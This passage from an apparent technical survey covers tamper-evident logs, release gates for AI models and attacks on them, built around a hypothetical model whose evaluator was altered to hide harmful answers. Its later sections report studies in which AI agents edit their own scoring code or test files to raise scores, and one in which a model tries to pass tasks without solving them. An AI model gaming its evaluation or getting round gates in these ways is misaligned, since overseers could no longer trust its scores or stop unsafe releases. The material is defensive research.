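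An inclusion proof in a log of eight entries needs three hashes, because each step up the tree covers twice as many entries and 8 = 2³. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of one million entries needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Doubling the log adds one more hash. Laurie and colleagues give the upper limit for a consistency proof as ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 21 for a million entries. *Right to History* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed about 3 KB of proof.

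### Different histories for different readers

These proofs connect one tree head to another, but they don't ensure that every reader receives the same tree head. A dishonest operator could keep two trees, giving the gate one in which the sixth entry is variant B's pass and the safety team one without it. Both trees would produce valid proofs. Engineers call this attack a split view. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their auditing methods can miss it, and conclude that readers have to treat the log as a trusted third party.

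Readers can expose a split view by comparing tree heads. Two heads signed by the operator that cover the same number of entries but have different roots are evidence of two histories. *Witnesses*, outside services that store the latest tree head they have received from a log, make this comparison routine. When the operator presents a new head, a witness checks the consistency proof and adds its own signature if the proof is correct. The specification *tlog cosignature* recommends that readers check for a quorum of these signatures before they trust an inclusion proof.

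In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda sets up a log whose readers require signatures from two of three witnesses. To maintain two histories, the operator would need two signatures on each, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. A quorum of three out of ten gives less protection, because the operator could show each history to a different group of three. Valsorda therefore recommends that monitors of such a log regularly receive signatures from at least eight of the ten witnesses, because any eight must include at least one member of any group of three.

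An operator can also hide new entries by giving a monitor an old tree head. Valsorda's remedy is to check the time on the witnesses' signatures.

Witnesses take few resources to run, since each stores only one tree head per log. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports 15 dedicated devices held by trusted custodians. But witnesses do not examine the entries. They would sign a tree head that includes variant B's false result, because the log grew correctly when the company added it.

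### DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency

Public logs of this kind came into use after an intruder took over the servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in 2011. Certificate authorities are companies that sign certificates, which are statements that a public key belongs to a particular website. A website presents its certificate when a browser connects to it, and the browser trusts a fixed list of certificate authorities.

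*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report of the official investigation, dates the intrusion into DigiNotar to 17 June and the first rogue certificate to 10 July. It identifies 531 rogue certificates. Attackers used one, issued for Google's domains, to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. Its signature was valid because the intruder had used DigiNotar's own key.

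DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July but kept it secret, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011). It acknowledged the breach only after someone in Iran got a warning while logging in to Gmail and wrote about it on a forum. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip* records that the attack led to DigiNotar's bankruptcy.

DigiNotar's own logs were of limited use to the investigators because the company kept most of them on servers that the intruder controlled, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found evidence of tampering. Investigators could treat suspicious entries as clues to what the intruder had done, but they could not conclude from a lack of such entries that nothing had happened. Because nobody could compile a complete list of the rogue certificates, the industry's rules required revoking every certificate from the affected authorities, including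 the genuine ones.

The hack motivated Certificate Transparency, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Certificate authorities now submit their certificates to public logs, and many browsers reject a certificate unless at least two logs have signed a receipt for it. An intruder with a certificate authority's key can still sign a certificate for Google, but these browsers will reject it unless the intruder submits it to the logs, where Google can find it.

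The same Cloudflare report describes a case where this failed. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public domain name lookup service, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were for internal testing. The certificates appeared in public logs, and Cloudflare runs a monitor that warns its customers about this problem. But Cloudflare noticed only after outsiders reported the certificates in September 2025. Its monitor did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, and Cloudflare had not turned on alerts for all its domains because the monitor lacked good filters for the large number of routine certificates.

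*Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, by Yang and Nakarikanti, explains how Cloudflare later reduced unnecessary alerts for its customers. One customer had stopped reading the alerts because nearly all of them concerned normal certificate renewals. Cloudflare now records a hash of each public key when it creates the key, before the certificate reaches any log. The monitor checks each new log entry against these hashes and sends an alert only if none match.

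An evaluation team could do the same with a list of scheduled runs. Its monitor would report any result that was signed with the evaluator's key but didn't match a scheduled run, which might reveal a stolen key. It would not report variant B, because the company had scheduled that run.

### Sigstore's log

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, runs Rekor, a public log of software signatures. A signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a short-lived certificate for that identity. The signer's software then signs the artifact and sends the artifact's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor. Sigstore's *Threat Model* states that a valid signature shows only that someone logged in with the certificate's identity and signed at a particular time.

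According to the same document, an intruder who takes over Rekor could change timestamps or deny that a valid signature exists. Independent monitors may detect deletions and split views, but an intruder who also controls the monitors could alter past entries without setting off an alert.

Version 2 of Rekor stores the log as static files that anyone can download in bulk, and starts a new log each year. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, it has no search function, does not store attestations, and leaves timestamps to a separate service. Sigstore had planned to make version 2 the default, but its *Rekor evolution* explains that version 1 will remain the default on the public service for now, because version 2 would break older clients and a coming cryptography change will break clients again. Projects can opt in to version 2.

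NVIDIA's AICR is a tool that signs software releases and validation evidence. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that the developers want to find any log entry made under their release identity that did not come from one of their releases, since such an entry would suggest a compromise. With version 1 of Rekor, they would have to fetch every project's entries one at a time, and they measured this scan as about 50 times slower than the log's growth. Version 2 supplies entries in bundles of 256, so a single program can keep up.

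A monitor could find relevant entries faster with a search function, but it would again have to trust the log's operator. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* points out that an ordinary search service can leave out results without the reader noticing. A careful monitor therefore downloads every entry, even if only a few concern it.

### Evaluation results as log entries

If the company submits variant B's signed result to version 2 of Rekor, Sigstore's current method sends only a hash of the signed statement, so the log does not contain the count of 14. The company cannot later substitute a different statement, but it cannot recover a lost one from the hash either. It has to store the statement, the model's answers and the observer's record somewhere else.

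Logs can also record lies, so the next difficulty is finding someone who can recognise a bad entry. Transparency.dev, which makes this point, compares who can do so for several logs. In certificate logs, only a domain's owner can tell whether a certificate for that domain is unauthorised. In the log for the Go programming language, anyone can check that each version of a software package has only one hash. In the log for USB Armory, a small open-source computer, anyone can rebuild the firmware from the listed source code and compare the result. The evaluator's operator expects variant B's signature, so someone has to repeat at least the scoring to recognise a bad entry, much as users rebuild the firmware.

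A log also cannot show results that nobody submits. If the gate accepts only logged results, developers must log every pass they want to use but can leave out failed runs. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting format for AI evaluations, lists such unreported runs as a "file-drawer" risk and suggests publishing hashes of private preregistrations. The company could apply this idea by logging each run before it starts, with the candidate's digest and a run number. A start without a matching result would then remain visible, and the gate could hold the candidate until someone explains the missing result.

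Valsorda notes that an inclusion proof shows an entry is in the log, but not that it is the latest entry on its subject. If the company discovers the error and logs a withdrawal of variant B's pass, the old proof still verifies. A gate that checks only this proof could promote variant B again from the same evidence, so it also needs to search later entries for withdrawals.

Some designs add checks on how the evaluation ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* recommends an append-only log for AI-generated scores. Readers could check from a logged record that the system had loaded the approved model and scoring rubric, and that nobody had changed the output since. For variant B, these checks would again depend on the outside observer's records.

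### Private and public logs

Many companies keep an ordinary log, where access rules control who can write and delete. It can hold full details, including confidential prompts and answers, but an administrator can change it without leaving evidence in the log itself. Signing each record does not solve this because, as Mih (2026) points out in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, someone can delete, reorder or backdate signed records and each remaining one will still verify.

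An internal append-only log makes changes to past entries detectable to anyone who has kept an earlier tree head. Companies can run Rekor themselves, and Red Hat describes a private installation that checks its log for consistency every minute. But an operator who controls both the log and every saved tree head can rebuild the tree and sign a new history. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents a log of AI systems' decisions without outside witnesses, and classes it as a local evidence mechanism for this reason. Teams should also check that their signing service includes a log. According to GitHub's *Artifact attestations*, attestations from public repositories go to Sigstore's public log, but the service for private repositories has no transparency log.

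Mih proposes that the company keep its entries private and send only small signed checkpoints to an outside witness. The witness learns how large the log is and when it grows, but the company can no longer rewrite old entries without contradicting a checkpoint it does not control.

Outsiders learn the most from a public log, but the company gives up more privacy. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that a Rekor entry can name the repository and the automated workflow behind a signature. Competitors could use this to learn how often the company tests its models and when a release is near. Sigsum (2022), another public log, publishes little more than a checksum and a signature for each entry.

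A hash can reveal a result if there are few possible results. Suppose outsiders know everything in a statement except the number of failures out of 1,000. They can hash all 1,001 possible statements and see which hash matches the one in the log. Adding a long random number to the statement prevents this. The company should do so before the first upload, because it cannot remove an entry from a public log.

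### Variant B in each kind of log

The table assumes that an outside observer recorded the evaluator's digest and kept the model's answers, and that the company wrote these records or their hashes to the log before promotion.

| Log | What an investigator can reconstruct after discovery | What could have raised an alarm before release |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access-controlled log | The whole run, if nobody with write access has changed it | The observer's records, if someone compared them with the approved digest or scored the answers again |
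| Internal append-only log | The whole run, with proof that it has not changed since an independent reader last saved a tree head | The same comparisons |
| Internal log with outside witnesses | The whole run, with proof that also convinces people outside the company | The same comparisons |
| Public log of hashes | When the evaluator signed, and whether the records that the company now produces are the originals | A conflicting result from a second evaluator, if the statements are available to compare |

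No log in the table would have stopped variant B by itself. A monitor, either a person or a program, has to check the observer's records and raise the alarm. Transparency.dev compares an unread log to a security camera that nobody watches, which helps explain a theft but not stop it. If the gate waits for the monitor to finish, variant B stays out of production. Otherwise, users may receive harmful answers until the monitor reports the mismatch.

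Once investigators discover a compromise, an append-only log can greatly reduce the work of finding other false passes. Suppose the altered scoring code ran for three weeks and the gate accepted only logged results. Investigators can find the first run with the unapproved digest and list every candidate that passed from then on. The company would have to re-evaluate those candidates but could keep its earlier results. If the attacker could edit the log, the company would be in DigiNotar's position and might have to discard every result the evaluator had ever signed.

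## Tests of release gates given misleading evidence

An attacker who cannot rewrite an append-only log can still give the gate a misleading record, such as an outdated result or one that the model's own developers signed. In 2026, researchers wrote misleading records themselves to test how software handles them. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla ran the most detailed test of a release gate. They defined when a stored result may stand in for a new one, then tried nine manipulations on three gates.

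### Six conditions for a valid record

Running every check after every change to a model is expensive, so teams reuse earlier results. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla call each check a *control*. Fairness evaluations and privacy tests are examples. For each control k, the policy contains a contract that sets the inputs the control depends on, D(k), the maximum age of its result, τ(k), and the keys that may sign it, S(k). A record is valid for a candidate at time t if it meets six conditions:

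1. Its signature verifies under a key in S(k).
2. It contains the digest of the control's current contract.
3. It contains the digest of the candidate's context, meaning its intended use, deployment setting and risk tier.
4. It lists exactly the inputs in D(k), and each digest it gives equals the digest of that input in the candidate.
5. It is recent enough: t ≤ (time of the run) + τ(k).
6. Its status is a pass.

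A candidate is *admissible* if it references the current policy and has a valid record for every control that policy requires at the candidate's risk tier. The gate releases admissible candidates and holds all others.

The contract digest saves work when the policy changes. If the company shortens the maximum age for privacy tests, only the privacy records become invalid. The candidate must still reference the whole current policy, so nobody can release it under the old rules.

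### Why reuse can be safe

Reuse is safe if it leads to the same decision as running everything again. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla show that reuse meets this condition under four assumptions. Let D\*(k) be the smallest set of inputs that can change the result of control k.

- The policy's list of inputs is complete: D\*(k) ⊆ D(k).
- The pipeline identifies every input by its digest.
- The same inputs always give the same result.
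- The gate releases only admissible candidates.

Controls without a valid record run again under either strategy, so they cannot cause a difference. For a control with a valid record, matching digests mean that the listed inputs have not changed. Because the list is complete, nothing else can affect the result, so a new run would return the stored result. The gate therefore receives the same results under either strategy. If the list were incomplete, an unlisted input could change the result while the stored record remained valid.

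Evaluations of language models often break the third assumption. The proposition also allows results that vary by chance, provided that both strategies apply the same statistical rule, but the same rule can give different decisions on two random samples. If the candidate with a true failure rate of 2.5% passed by chance and the pipeline stored that result, about 82% of new runs would give the opposite decision.

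A separate proposition covers the planner, the program that decides which controls to run after a change. If the gate takes the list of mandatory controls from the policy itself, the planner cannot cause the release of a candidate that lacks a valid record, because admissibility depends by definition only on the candidate, the policy and the records. A faulty planner can still waste computing time or cause a hold.

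Both propositions assume the controls' results are correct. If variant B's altered evaluator ran again, it would still fail to count most of the harmful answers. A full rerun would therefore lead to the same wrong release as reusing the earlier results.

### Nine manipulations and three gates

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a prototype with nine controls, three risk tiers and one authorised signer per control. In each scenario, they started with a release that had complete, valid evidence, changed something, and then applied one manipulation. They compared their full gate with the two laxer designs, the planner-trusting gate and the signature-only gate.

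| Manipulation | Planner-trusting | Signature-only | Full gate | Check that stopped it in the full gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset changes, but the planner skips the fairness check and the old result stands in | Released | Released | Held | Dataset digest |
| A team reuses a result from a different deployment | Released | Released | Held | Context digest |
| Someone edits a failed privacy result to a pass after signing | Released | Held | Held | Signature |
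| The model team signs its own robustness result | Released | Released | Held | List of keys that may sign this result |
| A team presents an expired result | Held | Released | Held | Maximum age |
| The policy changes between the evaluation and the release | Released | Held | Held | Digest of the current policy |
| A team submits a tier 3 system as tier 1 | Released | Released | Held | Context digest in the signed risk classification |
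| A mandatory explainability check never ran | Released | Held | Held | List of mandatory checks |
| The definition of the groups in the fairness check changes, but the policy does not list it as an input | Released | Released | Released | None |
| **Held in total** | **1 of 9** | **3 of 9** | **8 of 9** | |

All three gates also released two legitimate candidates and held one that had honestly failed a check.

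The planner-trusting gate succeeded only once, because of the planner. The gate did not examine the result's date, but the planner noticed that the result had expired and ran the check again, and the new run failed.

The signature-only gate stopped the edited privacy result because the signature no longer matched. It also stopped the missing-check and outdated-policy cases, because it requires a record for each mandatory check and compares the candidate's policy with the current one. It wrongly released six cases. In five of them, the full gate found a mismatch that a signature check alone could not reveal. For example, the model team's signature verified because the gate had the team's key, but only the full gate checked whether that key was allowed to sign a robustness result.

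Falsifying the risk tier failed because the tier is part of the candidate's context, so changing it changed the context digest. The signed risk classification still contained the old digest, so the full gate rejected it.

No gate stopped the undeclared input, because the stored fairness result was valid for every input the policy listed. To guard against such gaps, the planner runs every mandatory control when a changed file appears in no control's list. This does not help if the file appears in another control's list, because the planner then reruns only that control. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed the histories of 714 public pipelines to measure how often such gaps occur.

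The stricter checks take little time. In 95% of trials on a laptop, the full gate verified nine records within 0.4 milliseconds and 1,000 records within 45 milliseconds.

### A false result from an authorised evaluator

None of the nine manipulations involves an authorised evaluator that misreports its measurements. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla exclude this case by assumption and acknowledge that their scenarios do not test resistance to a compromised signer.

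Variant B's statement meets all six conditions, so the full gate would release it, though this is inferred from the gate's definition and was not observed in the test. The gate held the release with the edited privacy result because the edit came after the signature. It would accept the same edit made just before signing.

The same model could represent a remedy in which the company requires a second scoring of the stored answers, signed with a key that the evaluator cannot use. The gate would then hold variant B unless the attacker also compromised the second scorer or the stored answers.

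### What scripted attacks measure

*Assay*, the system for evidence about AI-assisted software, went through a similar test. Its developers wrote 12 scenarios for a small Python project. In each scenario, one script changed code and submitted evidence, and another acted as reviewer. The gate passed the three honest scenarios and blocked the nine dishonest ones.

In two of the dishonest scenarios, the scripted reviewer approved misleading evidence. One used a fake test command, which the gate rejected because it did not look like a program that runs tests. In the other, the script broke the code, replaced the test that would have caught the error with a placeholder, and ran the test suite, which passed. The gate blocked the change because fewer tests had run than before.

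An attacker could get around this count by adding an empty test for each test it removed. *Assay* proposes recording the identity of each test, which would make the comparison exact. Variant B's evaluator would pass either version of the rule, because it runs all 1,000 prompts and changes only how it scores the answers.

Scripted scenarios can settle yes-or-no questions about a gate's rules. Because these gates apply fixed rules, one example is enough to show that the signature-only gate will always accept evidence from a different deployment.

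The totals are less informative because they depend on which attacks the researchers chose. If Mukhopadhyay and Nalla had added three scenarios in which an authorised evaluator reports a false result, then by the inference above, the full gate's score would have fallen from 8 of 9 to 8 of 12 with no change to its code. Both teams designed the attacks as well as the defences, and *Assay*'s developers recommend independent testing for that reason. Both teams also ran too few honest scenarios to show how often a strict gate would delay legitimate releases.

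### Tampering in transit and corruption before signing

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the timing of an attack matters. They tested groups of cooperating AI agents rather than release gates, but the structure is similar. A language model turns a user's request into a list of requirements, software signs the list, and other software checks the final decision against it. The list corresponds to the evaluator's signed count.

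The researchers wrote 48 artificial business requests, each with three settings to decide and two mandatory requirements. One request, for example, required a vendor's VPN access to stay off whenever a security review was on. An orchestrator agent read the request and passed on the requirements. Two worker agents proposed settings, and another agent merged them into a decision. The main measure was the share of runs in which the system carried out a decision that broke one of the original requirements.

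They compared several ways to pass on the requirements:

- plain text
- a structured list
- a structured list, with a second language model checking the decision
- an unsigned *manifest*, which gives each requirement as an exact quotation from the request together with a rule that software can test
- a signed manifest

With either manifest, software dropped any requirement whose quotation did not appear in the request. It then checked the decision against the remaining requirements, allowed one repair, and refused to act if the decision still violated any of them. The two manifests differed only in the signature, so comparing them isolates the signature's effect.

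In the in-transit attack, a relay rewrote a requirement after the orchestrator had finished listing them. In the pre-signing attack, one misleading line in the request led the orchestrator to extract the wrong requirements. The table shows the share of runs that ended in an unsafe decision. The runs covered all 48 requests for Qwen3-8B and 36 for each of the other models.

| Model | No attack, either manifest | In transit, unsigned | In transit, signed | Before signing, unsigned | Before signing, signed |
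|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 79.2% | 0% | 41.7% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 50.0% | 0% | 80.6% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 91.7% | 0% | 100% | 97.2% |

The signature stopped every attack that altered the list in transit, because the altered list no longer matched the signature. Chen and colleagues treat this result as a sanity check, since any working signature scheme guarantees it. The drawback is that the system completed none of these requests, because it refused to act on the altered lists.

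Signing did not prevent the attack that took place before it. Every unsafe decision with a signed manifest followed from a list that was already wrong when the software signed it. The original runs used one shared secret key, so the researchers later repeated the signature checks with a separate public-key pair for each orchestrator, and all 129 signed manifests from this attack still verified. The quotation check could not remove the misleading line either, because the line was part of the request the orchestrator received.

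For gpt-oss-20b, results appear better with the signed manifest than with the unsigned one, even when the attack came first. Both versions started from identical lists, and the researchers attribute the difference to variation in how the later agents responded, not to the signature.

In a further test on Qwen3-8B, the researchers replaced the orchestrator's list with a correct signed one. Unsafe decisions fell to zero, both without an attack and under four kinds of later interference. The remaining risk was that the orchestrator would supply a wrong list, which the software could not detect.

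Strict enforcement may do harm when the list of requirements is wrong. Without an attack, gpt-oss-20b made unsafe decisions in 11.1% of runs with a signed manifest but only 2.8% with a plain structured list. The researchers attribute the higher rate to the software enforcing requirements that the orchestrator had extracted incorrectly. They did not test the difference for statistical significance.

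Having a second language model check the decision did not substitute for a signature. In runs using gpt-oss-20b and a structured list, tampering in transit caused unsafe decisions 83.3% of the time both with and without the second model, which also received the altered list.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often a release gate would fail, because they depend on how easily three fairly small models follow one misleading line. An altered scoring function, by contrast, changes the count in every run. The difference between the two attacks still applies to release gates, because a signature protects a statement only after someone signs it.

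### Checks before the signature

Chen and colleagues also proposed eight rules for checking a manifest before signing it. They implemented six of them and tested these on 240 recorded runs, half with the attack before signing and half with no attack. The checks blocked all 76 unsafe decisions that had followed the attack.

One check refused to sign in all 76 cases. It searched the user's own text for words such as "must" and required an acceptable manifest entry for every sentence containing one. The misleading line had removed or changed the entry, but the user's original sentence was still in the request.

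The six checks also refused 45.8% of the harmless requests for Qwen3-8B, 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% for gemma-4-12b. For Qwen3-8B, 7 of the 22 refusals prevented unsafe decisions and 4 blocked correct ones. The other 11 requests had failed or stopped even without the checks.

The perfect score against the attack is a best case, because the researchers took some of the words the checks look for from the attack's own three templates, and the attacker did not adapt. They acknowledge that an attacker who avoided those words could get past the checks.

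### Files that the signature leaves out

A correct signature can also cover too few files. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) studied the files around a model, including the wrapper code that builds the prompt and formats the answer, and the configuration files that the wrapper reads. Developers often sign the weights or the software container but leave these files unsigned so they can edit them.

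Arif and colleagues changed only the wrapper and configuration files of 15 models to add harmless text to their answers. Signing just the weights or containers did not block the change, because the signed files were still intact. If developers sign the whole bundle and verify it when the model runs, any later change to the wrapper invalidates the signature. The researchers derived this from how signatures work and did not measure it.

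The percentages are harder to interpret. The added text appeared in 90% to 100% of answers without a defence and in 73% to 82% with partial signing. The paper attributes such differences to how the software displayed, parsed or filtered the answers, but it is unclear why signing unchanged files would affect any of these. The finding that partial signing fails to block the change does not depend on these percentages.

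Variant B's pipeline has a similar gap. Its digest covers the weights, a configuration file and the tokenizer, but not the wrapper. The company could evaluate a model with a wrapper that includes an instruction to refuse harmful requests, then release it with one that does not. The gate would receive the same digest both times. The candidate's digest should cover every file that affects its answers, or the evaluation record should list the wrapper as an input that must match the one in production.

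### A proposed gate without test results

Tan and colleagues proposed their gate for language models in March 2026. It covers models, datasets and software packages that a team brings in from outside, and the models it releases. Developers attach signed claims about how they trained a model, including the data, code, software environment and settings. Claims about the release cover its file format, any code inside it, the results of security scans, and a summary of evaluations.

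The design allows for artifacts with poor records. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model from a public hub. The model has no signing identity and uses a file format that can run code during loading. The gate scans the files, quarantines the model and records which claims are missing. If the team then loads the model in an isolated environment and sees suspicious network connections, the gate can block the model.

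This should work better against missing evidence than against false evidence. Variant B has a complete, signed evaluation summary, so nothing in its records would be grounds for quarantine. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static checks cannot fully detect threats in a model's behaviour, such as subtle backdoors, and suggest further tests for high-risk models.

Their paper contains a plan for an evaluation but no results. They intended to test the gate with a compromised software package, malicious files from a model hub, and models with backdoors. For each attack, they would measure the share of steps at which at least one of the gate's rules reacts. They also planned to record the gate's final decisions, which would be more informative because a rule can react without stopping a release. They would measure delay and false alarms on harmless artifacts, but the plan includes no scenario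 in which an authorised evaluator signs a false result. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have published a full paper with the results.

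## Tests of evaluators that the evaluated system can alter

In the tests so far, researchers acted as intruders or dishonest colleagues, but a false pass can also arise without either. A company can assign an AI agent, a language model that edits files and runs programs, to train another model and raise its score. If the agent can write to the evaluator's files, it can raise the score by improving the model or by changing the scoring code. Suppose the company told the agent to bring variant B's failures below 2%, and the agent edited the scoring function. The evaluator would then sign the false count with the right key.

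Researchers call it reward hacking when a model subverts the function that scores it. NIST advises that scoring functions must resist such subversion, and considers this especially difficult when the model is an agent.

### RewardHackingAgents

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how often agents interfered with their own evaluation. Each trial started with a fresh folder containing a training script, an evaluation script and the data. The agent proposed edits to these files, and a separate program applied the edits, trained the model and evaluated it. The tasks were predicting credit risk from tables, classifying small images, and deciding whether sentences were positive or negative. Each agent used one of two small language models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) or Qwen1.5 (7 billion).

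The study covers two kinds of interference. In *evaluator tampering*, the agent changes how the evaluation script computes or reports the score. In *leakage*, the training script reads the held-out test data or its answers. Only tampering produces a false pass as defined here. A model that has learned the test answers would also pass an untampered run of the same evaluation, so repeating the run would not reveal the leakage.

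The runner collects three signals:

- the evaluator's digest, which changes if the agent edits the evaluation script
- a log of every file that the training script reads, which reveals leakage
- the difference between the reported score and a reference score from a separate scoring script

Atinafu and Cohen treat a changed digest as direct evidence of tampering and a logged read of test data as direct evidence of attempted leakage. If the two scores differ but there is no changed digest or logged read, they label the episode inconclusive.

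Every experiment ran under four protection regimes. Each regime and model had 120 episodes with a scripted attacker, 120 with a control that edited nothing, and 240 with "natural" agents, which were prompted to improve the score with no suggestion to tamper. The total was 3,840 episodes. The table gives the share of episodes in which interference succeeded, which was the same for both models.

| Regime | Scripted tampering | Scripted leakage | Natural agents, either kind |
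|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

To lock the evaluator, the runner computes the score with an untouched copy of the code kept outside the agent's folder. The agent can still edit its own copy, but this does not affect the score, so the zeros for tampering follow from the design. The more useful finding from the scripted attacks is that each protection left the other route completely open.

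Natural agents attempted to tamper in about half of their episodes and never attempted leakage. No attempt succeeded when a lock was in place, but without it, the scores reported in compromised episodes were above the reference score.

Locking increased the median running time by 25–31% with natural agents but by only about 2% with the control. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the natural agents' repeated evaluations, each of which needed extra trusted scoring. A release gate usually evaluates a finished candidate once, so the increase in its running time may be closer to 2%.

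### False alarms and the two agent types

The detectors raised no false alarms in 960 control episodes, but the control made no edits and so could not change the evaluator's digest. In a working pipeline, an engineer who fixes a bug in the evaluator also changes its digest. The test does not show how often the detectors would flag such edits.

The control shows why a score difference alone is poor evidence. Without protection, the reported and reference scores differed in 7 of 120 episodes with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen, although nobody had edited anything. A gate that held every candidate with such a difference would have stopped about 5% of these unedited runs. But a rule that also requires a changed digest would miss manipulation that preserves the digest, which Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge their protections do not cover.

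The 50% tampering rate for natural agents combines two agent types, "naive" and "instruction", with equal numbers of episodes. If one type tampered every time and the other never did, the combined rate would be exactly 50% for both models, as reported. Atinafu and Cohen do not give separate rates, so this explanation is possible but unconfirmed. If it is right, all the tampering came from one agent type, and the 50% figure does not mean that any given agent has an even chance of tampering.

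The count also does not distinguish deliberate tampering from accidental edits. Any proposed edit to the evaluation script counts as an attempt, and a small model may rewrite that file clumsily while trying to improve the training code. The release risk is the same whether or not the edit was deliberate, because the gate receives a score that is too high.

### Separating the grader from the agent's code

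An outside copy of the scoring code is enough when the grader only has to measure a finished model. Programming tasks are harder, because the grader usually has to run code that the agent wrote, and this code can interfere with the tests around it. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, address this problem with *privilege separation*, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs. Their framework, SplitBench, separates doing the task, running the result and judging it:

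1. The agent works in its own environment. When it stops, SplitBench copies the files that the agent changed within permitted folders and records their digests.
2. SplitBench adds these files to a fresh copy of the original system. Each test, or group of tests that belong together, runs in a new environment without network access.
3. A small program in that environment runs the agent's code on the test inputs and returns the outputs. It does not have the expected answers.
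4. A trusted grader outside the environment compares the outputs with the expected answers and decides whether the agent passes.

In one task, the agent extends a small scripting language so that the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` returns every second letter, "ace". The test environment receives the expression, but only the grader has the answer. If the agent's code takes over the test environment, it can report that every test passed, but the grader ignores such reports and checks for "ace".

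Houlamy and colleagues compared SplitBench with seven existing arrangements, including Inspect AI from the UK AI Security Institute, a standard from the AI testing organisation METR, and three versions of Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks.

| Framework | Where the agent's code runs during grading | What can still affect the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect AI | Usually the sandbox where the agent worked | Files and tools that the agent left there |
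| SWE-bench harness | A fresh container | A test log that the agent's code can write to |
| METR Task Standard | The agent's container | Anything that gets past the separation between user accounts |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent's machine | Changes that the agent made to the machine |
| Harbor, shared container | The agent's container | Changes that the agent made to the container |
| Harbor, separate verifier | A separate container | Extra files among the agent's changes |
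| Harbor with Rewardkit Worker | A separate container, under a restricted account | A failure of the permissions that protect the answers in that container |
| SplitBench | A new environment for each test or group of tests | The outputs, which the grader checks against answers stored elsewhere |

According to this comparison, only SplitBench is designed to prevent all three of these problems: false test reports, interference between tests, and outputs crafted to disrupt the grader. No framework fully prevents an agent from misusing a network service it is allowed to use. SplitBench's developers made the comparison and chose its categories.

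### Results of the SplitBench tests

Houlamy and colleagues used AI coding agents to convert tasks from two existing benchmarks, DeepSWE v1.1 and Terminal-Bench 2.0, to the new design. The agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks, half of them for about $10 or less each. Most of the remaining tasks required something SplitBench cannot grade, such as a running service or a speed target.

The researchers then gave the same files to the original graders and to SplitBench. The verdicts agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In another 12, the agent had edited the test files to match its solution or added tests that did not compile. The original grader ran the agent's files, while SplitBench used the benchmark's own. The agents used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol and were not told to attack the grader,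 so current models sometimes alter their tests during ordinary work.

During the conversion, agents wrote 429 deliberate attacks. The original graders accepted 230 of them, and SplitBench accepted none. The researchers admitted a converted task only after it had rejected all its attacks, so SplitBench's zero is not an independent result.

In a second, fairer campaign, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pass each task without solving it, once with only a description of SplitBench and once with the task's grading code as well. It never had the expected answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. SplitBench rejected 84% of the completed attempts made without the grading code and 75% of those made with it.

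The other 64 attempts passed, but none through a flaw in SplitBench itself:

| Reason for the pass | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The task's original tests were too weak | 47 |
| The answers were already public | 12 |
| The code produced the expected results without the feature that the task required | 3 |
| The conversion contained an error | 2 |

Weak tests cause the same problem as variant C, which passes because no prompt in the evaluation exposes its fault. In one task, the test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the answer file. Privilege separation protects the verdict from tampering but does not improve the questions. One of the two conversion errors was a comment in the grading code that contained the expected answer. A careful human reviewer could have noticed it.

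The researchers also attacked the original graders, but the model's safeguards stopped 264 of the 360 attempts. Of the 96 that finished, 71 passed without solving the task, and SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when it graded the same files. Houlamy and colleagues consider this sample too small for a general claim.

SplitBench depends on the software that isolates its environments, and the researchers told the attacker not to try to break out. SplitBench also makes an exception in 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, where it accepts the test program's own report on whether existing features still work, because rewriting thousands of such tests would take a lot of work. An agent could forge that part of the result, but it would still need to produce correct outputs for the new feature.

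### High scores from an unaltered scorer

Locking the scorer does not help if the test environment exposes the answers. This happened in *EvoTrainer*, where an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 manages the training of other models. The agent examines each finished version, proposes the next one and recommends which to promote. A person approves each training run and confirms each promotion.

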